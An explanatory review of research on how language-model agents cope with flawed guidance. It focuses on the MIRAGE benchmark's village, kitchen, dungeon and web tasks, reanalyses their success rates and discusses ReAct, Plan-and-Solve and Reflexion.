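# How Language-Model Agents Handle Imperfect Guidance

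## How an agent uses guidance

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to an environment in which it can act, such as a website, a code repository, a simulated kitchen or a game. A user or test designer sets the goal and usually supplies some help, called guidance. For example, a shopping agent might get a list of the clicks that completed a similar order, and a cooking agent might get a recipe. Guidance is often wrong in places because people write it from memory or for a slightly different job, language models make mistakes when generating it, and websites change after someone has described them. Researchers have begun to measure how agents handle these errors.

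### The agent loop

Agents run in a loop. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A surrounding program, the harness, takes the user's input, and the model generates either a reply or a tool call, which is a command for another program to carry out. The result of each tool call goes back into the model's input, and the model generates again. The AI company Anthropic recommends the same design, a while-loop that alternates model calls with tool calls, for testing agents.

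Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, write one turn of the loop as

a_t = π(o_t, goal, guide)

where t counts the steps, o_t is the observation at step t (what the environment shows the agent), a_t is the action, and π, the policy, is whatever turns the inputs into an action, here the language model. The goal and the guide carry no subscript. The observation is fresh at every step, while the guide stays as its author left it. Nothing in the formula ranks one above the other either: the model receives both as text and has to work out for itself which to believe when they disagree.

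The formula leaves out memory. Fu and colleagues also give the agent the history of the episode in their experiments, and *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the agent's context as that history, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t). A fuller version is therefore a_t = π(c_t, goal, guide). The history matters when guidance is flawed because a mistake may only show over several steps, when the agent has followed the guide but not ended up where it should have. The history also takes up space in the input. Anthropic points out that an agent running in a loop generates more and more data that could be relevant to the next turn, in addition to its system instructions, tools and external data. Late in a long task, the guide may be a small part of what the model reads.

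In an example from the navigation tasks of Fu and colleagues, an agent has to reach a house in a village, which is a grid of 12 by 12 tiles. The agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of tiles around it and the direction it is facing. It can go forward, turn left, turn right or turn around. Its route guide includes the instruction "turn left at the intersection", but construction barriers now close the road on the left.

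For the first few steps, the observation shows road ahead and no intersection, and the model outputs "forward". Then the intersection and the barriers come into view. The context now holds a clear goal, a line of guidance, and an observation that contradicts the guidance. The agent can turn left anyway and spend its remaining steps against the barriers, or it can drive on and look for another route. Fu and colleagues check that every altered map has an open route, so no agent fails because the task is impossible.

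How easily the agent can catch the problem probably depends on how the guide describes the route. Fu and colleagues use three kinds of guide. The agent can follow a tile-counting guide ("Move forward 3 tiles") without reading its surroundings. A turn-by-turn guide ("turn left at the first intersection") requires it to recognise an intersection. The third kind describes scenery, such as a group of green pines behind to the right and a house ahead, and the agent must keep watching until the scene matches. This takes more work to follow, but it lets the agent check the guide against what it sees.

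### Where guidance comes from

The oldest source of guidance is a person who knows the job and writes down how to do it, as in a manual, a recipe or the route guide above. A person can also do the task while someone records it, and the record, called a trajectory, serves as a demonstration. Yao and colleagues put one to six human trajectories into the model's prompt. For their web tasks, Fu and colleagues recorded 450 successful human runs and turned them into step-by-step instructions, precise enough to specify which of several "Edit" links on a page to click.

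A designer can let the system search a store of past cases for a demonstration instead of choosing one by hand. *AutoManual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a library of program code that solved earlier tasks and gives the agent the code from the most similar one. If the library has no success for that type of task, the agent gets a written reflection on a failure. The retrieved example may or may not share the crucial step of the current task.

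A workflow is less specific than a demonstration. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines it as an ordered list of subgoals, W = (g_1, …, g_T). The model works out its own trajectory τ_i for each subgoal g_i, so it chooses the steps within the workflow author's overall plan. A workflow for the village would be "Reach the intersection, reach the western road, find the house." A heuristic is even less specific, giving strategic advice without a full plan. One heuristic from Fu and colleagues' dungeon game is to craft a particular weapon before meeting the final boss.

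Agents also write guidance for themselves. In the system of Chen and colleagues, a Planner attempts a task and a Builder, also a language model, reads the trajectory and adds or revises rules. Each rule has a type (such as a success process or an unsolved error), a statement of what it covers, an example, and a log of its use. A Formulator then compiles the rules into a manual, which can guide a smaller model that took no part in the exploration. Humans supply only one simple example and a few starting rules derived from it. Language models invent things when they summarise long trajectories, and a Builder might record a failed attempt as a way to succeed. Chen and colleagues therefore have the Builder first decide whether the main error came from imperfect rules or from a Planner that did not follow them.

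Designers give agents guidance for two reasons. The first is that a good guide cuts out most of the searching. The village agent sees only 9 of 144 tiles, so without directions it has to wander. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household used in many agent experiments, a single task can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps.

The other reason is that the model lacks some of the knowledge it needs. Nobody can deduce the seasonings of a particular taco from general intelligence, and in Fu and colleagues' kitchen a dish counts only if it matches the recipe exactly. Chen and colleagues similarly note that each robot or game has its own action functions, so earlier systems included detailed instructions and worked examples to familiarise the model with them.

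Both reasons assume that the guide's author knows better than the model. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption should be re-examined now that models solve harder problems on their own, because a prescribed workflow can keep a model from finding a better strategy. Some workflows still help, so they don't conclude that designers should drop guidance.

### A flawed guide, an unclear goal and planted text

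At the closed road, the agent knows its destination but has the wrong route. All of Fu and colleagues' main tasks follow this pattern. The goal is stable and unambiguous, but the guide is missing a step, contains a false detail or is vaguely worded, or the world has changed since the guide was written.

Suppose instead that every road is open, but the user asked for "the Millers' house" and two Miller families live in the village. Now the goal is unclear, and driving around won't settle it. Fu and colleagues tested a kitchen version of this problem in a side experiment. A customer asks for sushi, several sushi recipes exist, and the agent has an extra action that lets it ask the customer which one. The environment can expose a bad route, as when a barrier stops the agent, but it often can't show that the agent misunderstood the request. Nothing in the kitchen stops the agent from making the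 wrong sushi. Fu and colleagues grant that vague guidance partly overlaps with unclear goals. A recipe that ends "season to taste" leaves open both how to proceed and what result the customer wants.

Text that an attacker plants in an agent's context to mislead it is a security problem with its own research. It differs from honest error, such as that in the route guide, whose writer wanted the agent to reach its destination.

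### ReAct, Plan-and-Solve and Reflexion

Experiments on guidance repeatedly use three ways of running the loop. All three can work with a fixed model, changing only what the model reads and writes between actions.

**ReAct**, from Yao and colleagues, lets the model write thoughts between actions. It expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action from L that does not change the environment or produce an observation, but is added to the context for the next step. At the barriers, a ReAct agent might write that the left road is closed and that it will try the next turning, and then output "forward". The model can also use thoughts to break a goal into parts, track progress or bring in common sense. In the version that Fu and colleagues run, thinking is an explicit action to which the environment returns "OK", and the prompt contains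 one worked example.

Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts themselves contribute. Yao and colleagues reported a 71% success rate on ALFWorld for their best ReAct prompt, against 45% for the best prompt with actions only. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on such tasks mainly to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and finds that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms can disrupt it. If that is right, a ReAct agent already depends heavily on one piece of guidance, the examples in its prompt, before anyone gives it a route.

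**Plan-and-Solve** began as a prompt for reasoning problems such as school arithmetic. To stop models from skipping steps, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, told the model to plan the whole solution and then carry it out in a single response. That would suit an agent badly, since a complete plan for the village would include the closed road. Fu and colleagues use an adapted version that plans one step at a time. A planner reads the history, the earlier plan steps and the guide, then writes the next step, such as "go to the intersection and turn left". A separate ReAct agent carries out that step until it decides to stop or uses up its budget of twelve actions in navigation and cooking, or fifteen in the game. The planner then writes another step, with the encounter at the barriers now in its history.

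**Reflexion** (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds retries. It splits the work among an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that writes down what went wrong. The agent keeps these notes, usually one to three, in memory for the next attempt. The Evaluator can be very simple. In ALFWorld, one version triggers a reflection when the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or when it takes more than 30 actions. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) runs Reflexion on top of ReAct, with the Evaluator scoring after each action.

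Fu and colleagues allow a Reflexion agent up to three attempts and rewind the environment before each. They warn against comparing it directly with agents that get one attempt. Outside a test, an agent may also be unable to undo an order it has placed. Fu and colleagues observe that most methods of this kind implicitly attribute a failure to the agent's own reasoning, when the fault may lie in the guide. In that case, an agent that notes "I turned too early" will try the same guide again with more care, and its note becomes another piece of flawed guidance.

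### Success rate and the no-guidance baseline

The usual measure is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. The criteria for completion depend on the environment. In the village, the agent must reach a tile next to the destination within a step limit, and in the dungeon, it must beat the boss and survive. Partial credit is a separate measure. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, Yao and colleagues report the average share of requested attributes that the chosen product has. They also report the success rate, which counts only products that meet every requirement.

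Fu and colleagues run 100 village, kitchen or dungeon tasks for each condition, so each task counts for one percentage point. If the tasks are independent and the true success rate is 50%, the standard error for each condition is 5 points, so a gap of three or four points between two conditions is weak evidence of a real difference.

An agent's success rate with a flawed guide means little without a comparison. Comparing it with the agent's success rate on the same tasks with a sound guide shows how much the flaw hurts performance. The no-guidance baseline, which is the agent's success rate on those tasks with no guide, shows whether the flawed guide still helps. For example, if a hypothetical agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with a sound guide, 50% with a flawed one and 30% with none, the flaw lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points, but the flawed guide is still 20 points better than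 no guide. If the baseline were 60%, the agent would do better to ignore the flawed guide.

Agents described as having "no guidance" usually still get some help. Fu and colleagues use a ReAct agent as their baseline, and its prompt contains one worked example. They give no baseline for the kitchen, because an agent without the recipe has no meaningful basis for choosing what to cook.

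## Four ways guidance can be flawed, and a benchmark built on them

The village, the kitchen and the dungeon all come from MIRAGE, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It is different from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents for hallucinations, and from the MIRAGE in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026). Fu and colleagues add a known flaw to a working guide so that they can trace a drop in an agent's success rate to its cause. They sort the flaws into four types.

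### Incomplete, incorrect, underspecified and misaligned

**Incomplete** guidance lacks a step or fact that the agent needs. A web guide might skip the step of opening a product's page and go straight to adding the product to the cart.

**Incorrect** guidance contains a false statement. A dungeon guide might list a wrong component in the recipe for a Fire Staff, and an agent that follows the recipe won't get a usable weapon.

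**Underspecified** guidance is so vague or compressed that the agent has to infer details before it can act. For example, a full kitchen recipe includes steps to chop the raw mushroom and then boil the raw, chopped mushroom. The vague version omits the words "raw" and "chopped", so the agent has to keep track of what state the mushroom should be in.

**Misaligned** guidance would be right in another state of the environment but is wrong in the current one. An example is the route guide that sends the agent down a road blocked by construction barriers.

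Fu and colleagues do not build every type in every setting. The table below gives the flaws they describe, under the types they assign.

| Type | Village | Kitchen | Dungeon | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | none | Recipe without the ingredients' locations | Plan that leaves out some levels | Instructions with one step missing |
| Incorrect | Tile or turn counts off by one | Recipe for one serving when the agent must cook several with few tools | Crafting recipe that makes no valid weapon | Labels that differ from those on the page |
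| Underspecified | none | Steps that don't mention the ingredients' states | List of materials without their sources | Casual wording, or several steps in one sentence |
| Misaligned | Closed road, winter scenery, pedestrians, colour-changing lamps | Missing crops, spoiled stock, a similar dish's recipe, a novice's slips | Items with new names or in new places | Page updates that arrive late |

Their overview of the benchmark lists an "incorrect" entry for the kitchen, but they report no results for it, so their findings about incorrect guidance come from the other three settings.

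### Changing the guide or changing the world

Fu and colleagues make a guide and an environment disagree by either editing the guide (a "guide change") or altering the environment that a correct guide describes (an "environment change"). In principle, guide changes produce incomplete, incorrect and underspecified guidance, and environment changes produce misaligned guidance.

Both also occur when people give driving directions. Someone might mistakenly tell a driver to pass two intersections when there are three. Directions can also be correct when given but mislead the driver just as badly once roadworks start a week later.

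A benchmark that changes the environment needs a way to check that the agent can still succeed, because the change can remove the solution, as when barriers cut off the only road to a house. Changing only the guide cannot make a task impossible, since the environment is the same and the original solution still works.

### How MIRAGE builds a task

For a village task, a program lays patches of grass along the diagonal of the grid, with roads one tile wide between them, so that every area connects to the rest. It then puts the destination on a grass tile beside a road and adds trees and houses. The agent starts on a random road tile from the quarter farthest from the destination. The program describes the tiles around the agent either in sentences ("There is a group of green pines on the front-right") or as a grid of object labels.

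The program then finds a shortest path to the destination using breadth-first search, which checks every place the agent could reach in one step, then in two, and so on until it finds the destination. It translates the path into one of the three kinds of guide (tile counts, turns or scenery).

The program then introduces the flaw. To make an incorrect guide, it adds or subtracts one from some of the tile or turn counts. To make a misaligned guide, it leaves the text unchanged and places a 2 by 2 block of barriers on the planned path. It can also change the season from summer to winter, so that a guide mentioning green firs leads through snow-covered ones, or send pedestrians across the road.

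If the program finds that the barriers block every route, it moves them or generates a new map. It doesn't need to check for this in winter because the roads stay in place.

**The kitchen** works similarly. The agent is a chef who moves between a restaurant, a store, a farm and several harbours. The program picks one of five dish templates (sushi, fried rice, salad, baked seafood and taco), fills in the ingredients, and chooses a flavour with up to four seasonings. It then puts the ingredients where a person might expect them, with most seafood at the harbours. The correct guide contains the recipe and a list of these locations.

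Even with a correct guide, the chef may find a harbour occupied or catch the wrong fish. The environment can also change. A crop may be missing from the farm, in which case the program guarantees that another location stocks it. Ingredients in the restaurant may run out or spoil while the chef is away. The chef can notice an empty shelf on returning, but discovers spoiled food only when trying to use it.

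The dungeon generator first picks a final boss with one of eight elements and looks up which element beats it. Electric attacks, for example, do double damage to a water boss and none to an earth boss. It then chooses a weapon of the winning element and scatters the weapon's components over the earlier levels. The standard dungeon has two levels for collecting and crafting, a fight, another collecting level, a shop and the boss. A planner makes sure the agent can carry everything it needs. The program also sets the agent's starting health to cover the damage expected under an optimal plan, plus a small margin.

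Fu and colleagues give agents a way to work around each flaw in the dungeon guidance. An agent given a false crafting recipe can use a command at any time to list the true ones. If an item has a new name, a character or a book in the dungeon may explain it. Moved items stay on the same level, so an agent that doesn't find the Magic Catalyst on the ground might find it in a nearby chest.

**The web tasks** come from WebArena, an existing test environment with working websites that researchers can run themselves. Fu and colleagues use a shop, the shop's administration pages, a copy of the forum Reddit and a copy of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code. They did the 450 recorded runs themselves, so a person has solved each task.

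They then add flaws to these guides using a program, which drops a random step, and a language model, GPT-4o, which turns exact instructions into casual ones, merges steps that take place on the same page, or changes labels. GPT-4o's rewrites sometimes contain hallucinations, so a guide meant only to be vague may also contain something false. Fu and colleagues accept this as realistic, since people do use guides that language models have written, but they also provide versions that human annotators have corrected.

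Finally, five people tried a representative subset of the tasks. Fu and colleagues treat this as a sanity check and don't require that a person succeed. With flawed guides, people succeeded 44% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting and the flaw, so they can do these tasks but don't find all of them easy.

The solvability checks guarantee that a solution exists when the task begins, but not that one still exists after the agent has followed a bad guide for a while. A village agent can use up its steps on a wrong road, and a dungeon agent can lose its small health margin in a fight it entered with the wrong weapon. A failed attempt may therefore mean the agent never noticed the flaw, or noticed it too late.

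### Cases that fit the types badly

Suppose an agent is following a web guide whose next step is to click "Orders", but the link is in a menu that the agent hasn't opened because the guide omits that step. The designer knows that the guide is incomplete, but the agent sees only that the link isn't on the page. It would see the same thing if the guide's author had invented the link, or if the site had since removed it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may find the types hard to tell apart, and that a skipped step may look like an incorrect or misaligned guide.

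The types can be hard for the designer to tell apart too. One version of the false Fire Staff recipe only omits a component. Fu and colleagues class it as incorrect, but they class a web guide that omits a step as incomplete. A recipe with a missing component is false if it is read as a complete list, but the same is arguably true of a guide with a missing step. Similarly, they class a kitchen recipe without ingredient locations as incomplete, but a dungeon list of materials without locations as underspecified.

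The changed web interface is the most awkward case. Fu and colleagues' general description includes changes to a user interface's layout among the environment changes that would make a guide misaligned, but their overview lists "UI change" as incorrect. The reason is that they left the websites alone and had GPT-4o alter up to three labels in each guide, for example by changing the link "Orders" to "All Orders". (One passage in their appendix places the rewriting in the observation, but the prompt they gave GPT-4o asks it to revise the instruction.) If an edit to the guide introduces a wrong label, "incorrect" is the right type under their rule. But the edit is meant to imitate a website that has changed since someone described it, and a guide to such a website is stale.

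In the dungeon, they did the reverse and renamed the item itself, so the guide calls it Fire Essence and the environment calls it Fire Residue. This counts as misaligned. Yet the agent has much the same problem in the dungeon as on the website, because it must decide whether two names refer to one thing. If the context, the goal and the guide are the same, the model receives the same input whether the designer edited the guide or the world, so the designer's method can't by itself matter to the agent.

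The altered web labels are also much milder errors than the false crafting recipe. Fu and colleagues describe them as near-synonyms, abbreviations or slight rephrasings. An agent can often guess that "All Orders" means "Orders", but it can't make a Fire Staff from the wrong components. Comparing "incorrect" guidance between the web and the dungeon therefore partly means comparing mild errors with severe ones.

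The condition that uses a similar dish's recipe breaks the rule outright, because Fu and colleagues replaced the guide and left the kitchen unchanged. They did this to imitate a search system that returns a recipe close to the one the agent needs, and they classed the result as misaligned. The agent still gets key information about ingredients, seasonings and how to prepare them, but no step-by-step instructions, so the guide is also incomplete. It is better described as a mismatched example, since the recipe was meant for a different dish.

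The shortage of tools is an odd kind of incorrect guidance, because a recipe for one taco is still correct when the customer orders several. The chef's difficulty is scheduling the use of two pans across the servings.

In some of the "misaligned" conditions, the guide has no flaws. In the novice condition, the chef follows the recipe, but the environment introduces a random error, such as too much seasoning. In the web condition with late updates, the agent's click works, but the new page takes two to five steps to appear. In both cases, it would be a mistake for the agent to conclude that the guide is wrong. It should redo the dish or wait for the page, then continue with the guide.

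### Why the types follow the construction

Fu and colleagues classify each flaw by the change they made to a sufficient guide to create it. They know what they changed, but how an agent interprets the flawed guide is harder to establish and may differ between models, or even between two moments in one attempt. For example, a guide with a missing step looks fine until the agent reaches the gap. Classifying by the change also gives a flaw the same label for every model, whereas classifying by the agent's impression could put two models' failures on the same task under different types.

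*Mind the Error!* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) instead classifies errors by their content, for robots that follow spoken-style instructions through simulated buildings. The researchers swapped words in correct instructions to create three kinds of error: direction ("left" for "right"), object ("sofa" for "chair") and room ("bathroom" for "bedroom"). They chose mistakes that people plausibly make, such as confusing adjacent rooms or objects that often stand together. With up to three such errors in an instruction, success rates fell by as much as 25%.

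Sorting errors by content points to the evidence that could expose them. In one example from Taioli and colleagues, the instruction has "left" where it should have "right", and then mentions a big clock. An agent that turns left never sees the clock, and should infer that something is wrong. But the categories only suit navigation. A crafting recipe, for example, has no rooms that could be mixed up. Taioli and colleagues also edit only the instruction, so their benchmark has no case like the road that closes after someone has described it. The four types in MIRAGE are more abstract and can be applied to a village, a kitchen, a dungeon and a website.

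However, a researcher can learn little from the names in MIRAGE about what the agent should do. At the barriers, it should abandon the guide's route. In winter, it should keep to the route and recognise the firs under the snow. When a pedestrian blocks the way, it should wait a moment and then continue as instructed. All three conditions count as misaligned, and the main results combine them into one success rate. An agent that became more suspicious of its guide at the barriers could raise that rate while getting worse in the other two cases. Fu and colleagues also publish separate results for each condition in the simulated settings, so readers can regroup them by the right response.

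### Limits of the design

The web changes are simulated and fairly small. Fu and colleagues say that MIRAGE doesn't fully capture how real websites change over the years, as designers rearrange layouts and add or remove features. They suggest using archived copies of popular sites.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) is a benchmark along those lines. It contains an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that use archived web pages to recreate the designs of different eras. An early version may have its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one may interrupt the agent with pop-up advertisements. The tasks and the underlying data stay the same, so a difference in success between versions must come from the site's design. *TimeWarp* changes the environment itself, whereas MIRAGE only edits labels in the guide. But *TimeWarp* studies how well agents cope with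 the versions and how to train them to do so, and does not test agents with flawed guides. To measure directly how much stale web guidance hurts performance, a researcher could combine the two designs and give an agent on the newest version a guide to an older one.

MIRAGE also tests models only by prompting them, without any further training. The simulated settings use five models released in 2024 and 2025, and the web tasks use GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues leave open whether training on perfect guides alone would make an agent more fragile when given a bad one, and whether an agent that has learned to handle one flaw would cope better with others. The simulated settings would suit such experiments because the program can generate as many tasks as needed and make them harder as models improve, for instance with larger maps or deeper dungeons.

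Every task in MIRAGE is guaranteed to have a solution, which makes failures easier to interpret but leaves out situations in which an agent ought to stop. If the barriers closed every road to the house, a good agent would report that it can't get there. Zhang and colleagues include goals like this, which look reasonable but can't be achieved in the environment. An agent could do well on MIRAGE and still keep driving until it ran out of steps whenever no route existed.

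MIRAGE also gives agents more help in recovering from flawed guidance than they can expect elsewhere. A person who writes down a wrong recipe doesn't usually leave the right one within reach. In the village, Fu and colleagues add landmarks to the guides with wrong tile counts, such as a house that should be visible at the turning, to help the agent notice the error. An agent that copes with these guides may do worse with an equally wrong guide that gives only tile counts, because it would have no landmarks to check.

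## What flawed guidance costs, and when it is worse than none

With S for the success rate, the comparisons of a flawed guide with a sound one and with none are

loss = S_perfect − S_flawed

net value = S_flawed − S_none

The loss and the net value add up to S_perfect − S_none, the value of a sound guide to the agent. People need to know the loss when deciding how carefully to check a guide, and the net value when deciding whether to give the agent an unreliable guide that is the only one they have.

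In Fu and colleagues' summary of their village results, a ReAct agent running on GPT-4.1-mini gets one attempt at each task. It succeeds 85% of the time with a perfect guide, 72% with an incorrect one and 30% with none. The incorrect guide therefore leaves it 13 points below the perfect guide but 42 points above no guide. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent succeeds 63% of the time with a perfect guide, 19% with an incorrect one and 32% with none, so the incorrect guide leaves it 44 points below the perfect guide and 13 points below no guide.

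That −13 may be a mistake, though. In the detailed results, GPT-4o-mini scores 38% with wrong tile counts and 23% with wrong turn counts. These average 30.5%, within two points of its score with no guide.

### Which differences could be chance

A score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only for gaps of roughly 14 points or more. Scores near 0% or 100% vary less, so the threshold there is lower.

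Fu and colleagues also publish a standard error for each condition, calculated from how much the score varies between batches of ten tasks. For GPT-4.1-mini in the dungeon, it reaches 20.5 points. The stated 100 tasks would make ten batches, which can't produce a standard error above about 17 points. Every score for this model is also an even number, so it probably attempted only 50 tasks per condition. Its dungeon scores are therefore very imprecise. Below, a difference "survives" if it is more than twice its standard error, calculated from the published errors.

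The table gives success rates in percent for single-attempt ReAct agents, averaged from the detailed results, next to the scores of the human participants.

| Setting | Guidance | People | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Perfect | 96 | 85 | 61 | 58 | 38 | 58 |
| | Incorrect | 72 | 72 | 31 | 24 | 12 | 31 |
| | Misaligned | 78 | 75 | 28 | 32 | 17 | 36 |
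| | None | 44 | 30 | 32 | 10 | 1 | 32 |
| Kitchen | Perfect | 89 | 98 | 66 | 88 | 78 | 93 |
| | Incomplete | 78 | 96 | 48 | 88 | 76 | 94 |
| | Underspecified | 100 | 94 | 48 | 79 | 77 | 90 |
| | Misaligned | 100 | 91 | 43 | 47 | 41 | 72 |
| Dungeon | Perfect | 61 | 70 | 46 | 45 | 44 | 69 |
| | Incomplete | 67 | 48 | 28 | 17 | 11 | 32 |
| | Incorrect | 44 | 12 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 26 |
| | Underspecified | 83 | 52 | 22 | 16 | 2 | 39 |
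| | Misaligned | 78 | 42 | 15 | 29 | 22 | 42 |
| | None | 33 | 16 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The misaligned village scores here are higher than those in the published summary, which lists GPT-4.1-mini at 65%. The summary's figures equal the sum of the scores from seven conditions divided by eight. Dividing by seven gives 75% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### The village

The averages combine three kinds of guide that differ greatly even when correct, so it is clearer to compare each flawed guide with a correct one of the same kind.

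| Guide | Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile counts | Correct | 100 | 94 | 99 | 90 | 97 |
| | Wrong counts | 68 | 38 | 20 | 13 | 34 |
| | Closed road | 82 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| | Pedestrians and lamps | 80 | 70 | 81 | 70 | 75 |
| Turns | Correct | 64 | 29 | 30 | 10 | 27 |
| | Wrong counts | 76 | 23 | 27 | 10 | 27 |
| | Closed road | 72 | 16 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
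| | Pedestrians and lamps | 46 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 25 |
| Scenery | Correct | 90 | 60 | 44 | 15 | 50 |
| | Winter | 90 | 52 | 43 | 17 | 56 |
| | Closed road | 78 | 6 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| | Pedestrians and lamps | 74 | 26 | 45 | 8 | 49 |

Tile counts work almost perfectly when they are right, but when a road closes, four of the five models fall from at least 90% to 16% or less. Scenery guides are easier to check but don't protect these models; with them, GPT-4o-mini drops from 60% to 6%. Only GPT-4.1-mini copes with barriers under all three kinds of guide.

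Winter changes no model's score by more than 8 points, and none of the changes holds up under statistical testing. The misaligned average therefore combines this nearly harmless flaw with one that severely lowers most models' scores.

GPT-4.1-mini does better with wrong turn counts (76%) than with correct ones (64%), and the difference holds up. This is probably because the flawed guides also had landmarks added, which seem to help this model more than the wrong counts hurt it. How much a wrong turn count hurts performance on its own is unknown.

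A correct guide can also be useless to an agent that can't apply it. GPT-4o-mini scores 29% with correct turn directions and 32% with no guide, and Qwen3-235B scores 27% with the directions and 32% without a guide. Fu and colleagues report that perfect guidance helps every model in every setting with a baseline, but in the village this is true only when scores are averaged over the three kinds of guide.

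### The kitchen

Flawed guidance hardly lowers GPT-4.1-mini's scores in the kitchen. It scores 98% with a perfect guide and between 88% and 96% in every flawed condition. The largest drops, to 88%, come from a recipe for a similar dish and from the simulated novice's slips. With about 50 tasks, a 10-point drop is about five more failures.

The other models also manage fairly well without ingredient locations or with vague steps. Three of them lose at most 9 points. GPT-4o-mini loses 18, but that loss is not statistically significant. An ingredient can be in only a few places, so a chef without a list of locations can search them all.

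Changes to the kitchen lower scores more. When crops are missing from the farm, Qwen3-14B falls from 88% to 46%, Llama-3-70B from 78% to 42% and Qwen3-235B from 93% to 60%, although another location always stocks the missing crop. The novice's slips bring Llama-3-70B down to 21% but leave Qwen3-235B at 81%. The recipe is correct in that condition, so the drop measures how badly the agent handles accidents.

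These results don't show whether flawed guidance is better or worse than none, because the kitchen experiments had no baseline without a guide. A recipe that is missing its list of locations is surely better than no recipe, but a recipe for a similar dish might not be.

### The dungeon

The false crafting recipe does the most damage. It lowers GPT-4.1-mini's score from 70% to 12%, compared with 16% with no guide. The model's standard errors are large enough to account for the 4-point gap between the false recipe and no guide, but not for the 58-point drop. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the false recipe wiped out the guide's value, but not that it made the guide worse than none.

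The other four models still score 6 to 22 points higher with the false-recipe guide than with no guide. All of these gains survive except GPT-4o-mini's 6 points. These models score slightly higher than GPT-4.1-mini under the false recipe, though they were well behind or about level with it when the guide was perfect. A model that gains more from a sound guide can also lose more when one crucial line is false.

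GPT-4.1-mini's remaining dungeon losses (70% against 42% to 52%) look large but are not statistically significant. If both batches used the same dungeons, comparing each dungeon's results under the two guides would be more precise, but the published results give only averages.

The form of a vague guide matters too. Qwen3-235B reaches 49% with a list of materials for each level and 29% with a single list for the whole dungeon. Llama-3-70B reaches 4% and 0%, so neither list helps it much.

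Fu and colleagues conclude that incorrect and misaligned guidance cause the steepest drops, while models can fill in incomplete or vague guidance from general knowledge. The kitchen results fit this conclusion, since misaligned guidance causes the largest drop for every model there. The dungeon results for Llama-3-70B don't, since it scores 22% with a false recipe, 11% with missing levels and 2% with vague lists. A model may be able to use general knowledge to cook a mushroom, but not to locate the Magic Catalyst in a particular dungeon.

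### People, and a different way of running the agent

People also do worse in the village with flawed guides, scoring 72% and 78%, compared with 96% with a perfect guide. In the dungeon they do better with flawed guides, scoring 78% with a misaligned guide and 83% with a vague one, compared with 61% with a perfect one. Fu and colleagues suggest that imperfect guidance may make people more attentive.

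The samples look too small to support this. Only five people took part, and several of their scores (89%, 78% and 44%) match eight, seven and four successes out of nine. People may also have learned the game between attempts, which a model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier tasks can't do.

For GPT-4.1-mini, changing the way the agent runs can matter more than the flaw. The step-by-step version of Plan-and-Solve scores 56% in the village with a perfect guide, 25% with an incorrect one, 22% with a misaligned one and 10% with none. With a scenery guide and a closed road, ReAct succeeds 78% of the time and Plan-and-Solve never does. Fu and colleagues take its poor results as a sign that these tasks test recovery from bad information more than long-range planning. (Reflexion's retries add a few points at most in nearly every condition.)

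Very small models also show why a small loss isn't necessarily good news: a model that scores low even with a perfect guide has few points to lose. Qwen2.5-7B scores 14% in the village with a perfect guide and 8% with an incorrect one, a loss of only 6 points.

### The web tasks

Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4o fails many of the web tasks even with a perfect guide, for instance because it misreads tables or has no lasting memory. The table gives success rates in percent.

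| Site | Perfect | Step skipped | Casual wording | Steps merged | Labels changed | Page delayed | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit copy | 86.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 35.2 | 11.4 |
| Shop | 62.1 | 38.6 | 44.3 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 37.1 | 32.1 |
| Shop administration | 43.8 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| GitLab copy | 57.3 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 35.4 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 26.0 |

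The losses are large. On the Reddit copy, leaving out a single step lowers the score by 50 points, and rewriting the steps in casual language lowers it by 51. Across the four sites, every loss holds up except those from changed labels on the shop and its administration pages. Changed labels, which are near-synonyms of the real ones, are the mildest flaw on every site.

The net value is positive in all 20 cases. On the Reddit copy, the flawed guides add between 24 and 45 points, and all five gains are more than two standard errors above zero. On the other three sites, 11 of the 15 gains are within two standard errors of zero. The four exceptions are the gains from changed labels on all three sites and from casually worded guides on the shop. The 15 gains are all positive, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but weaker evidence than it seems because the five comparisons on each site share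 one no-guide run. If that run happened to go badly, all five gains on that site would be too large.

### Does degraded guidance do more harm than good?

Fu and colleagues write that "degraded guidance often does more harm than good". Taken literally, this means that degraded guidance is often worse than none, but the web table contradicts that.

Their claim comes from a separate experiment on the Reddit copy, in which they deleted a random 25%, 50% or 100% of the steps in each guide. Success fell sharply as they deleted more steps, and at 50% it was sometimes lower than with no guide. They show the intermediate results only in a graph and don't say how often this happened. The experiment covers one site, so it supports the narrower claim that a guide with half its steps missing can be worse than none.

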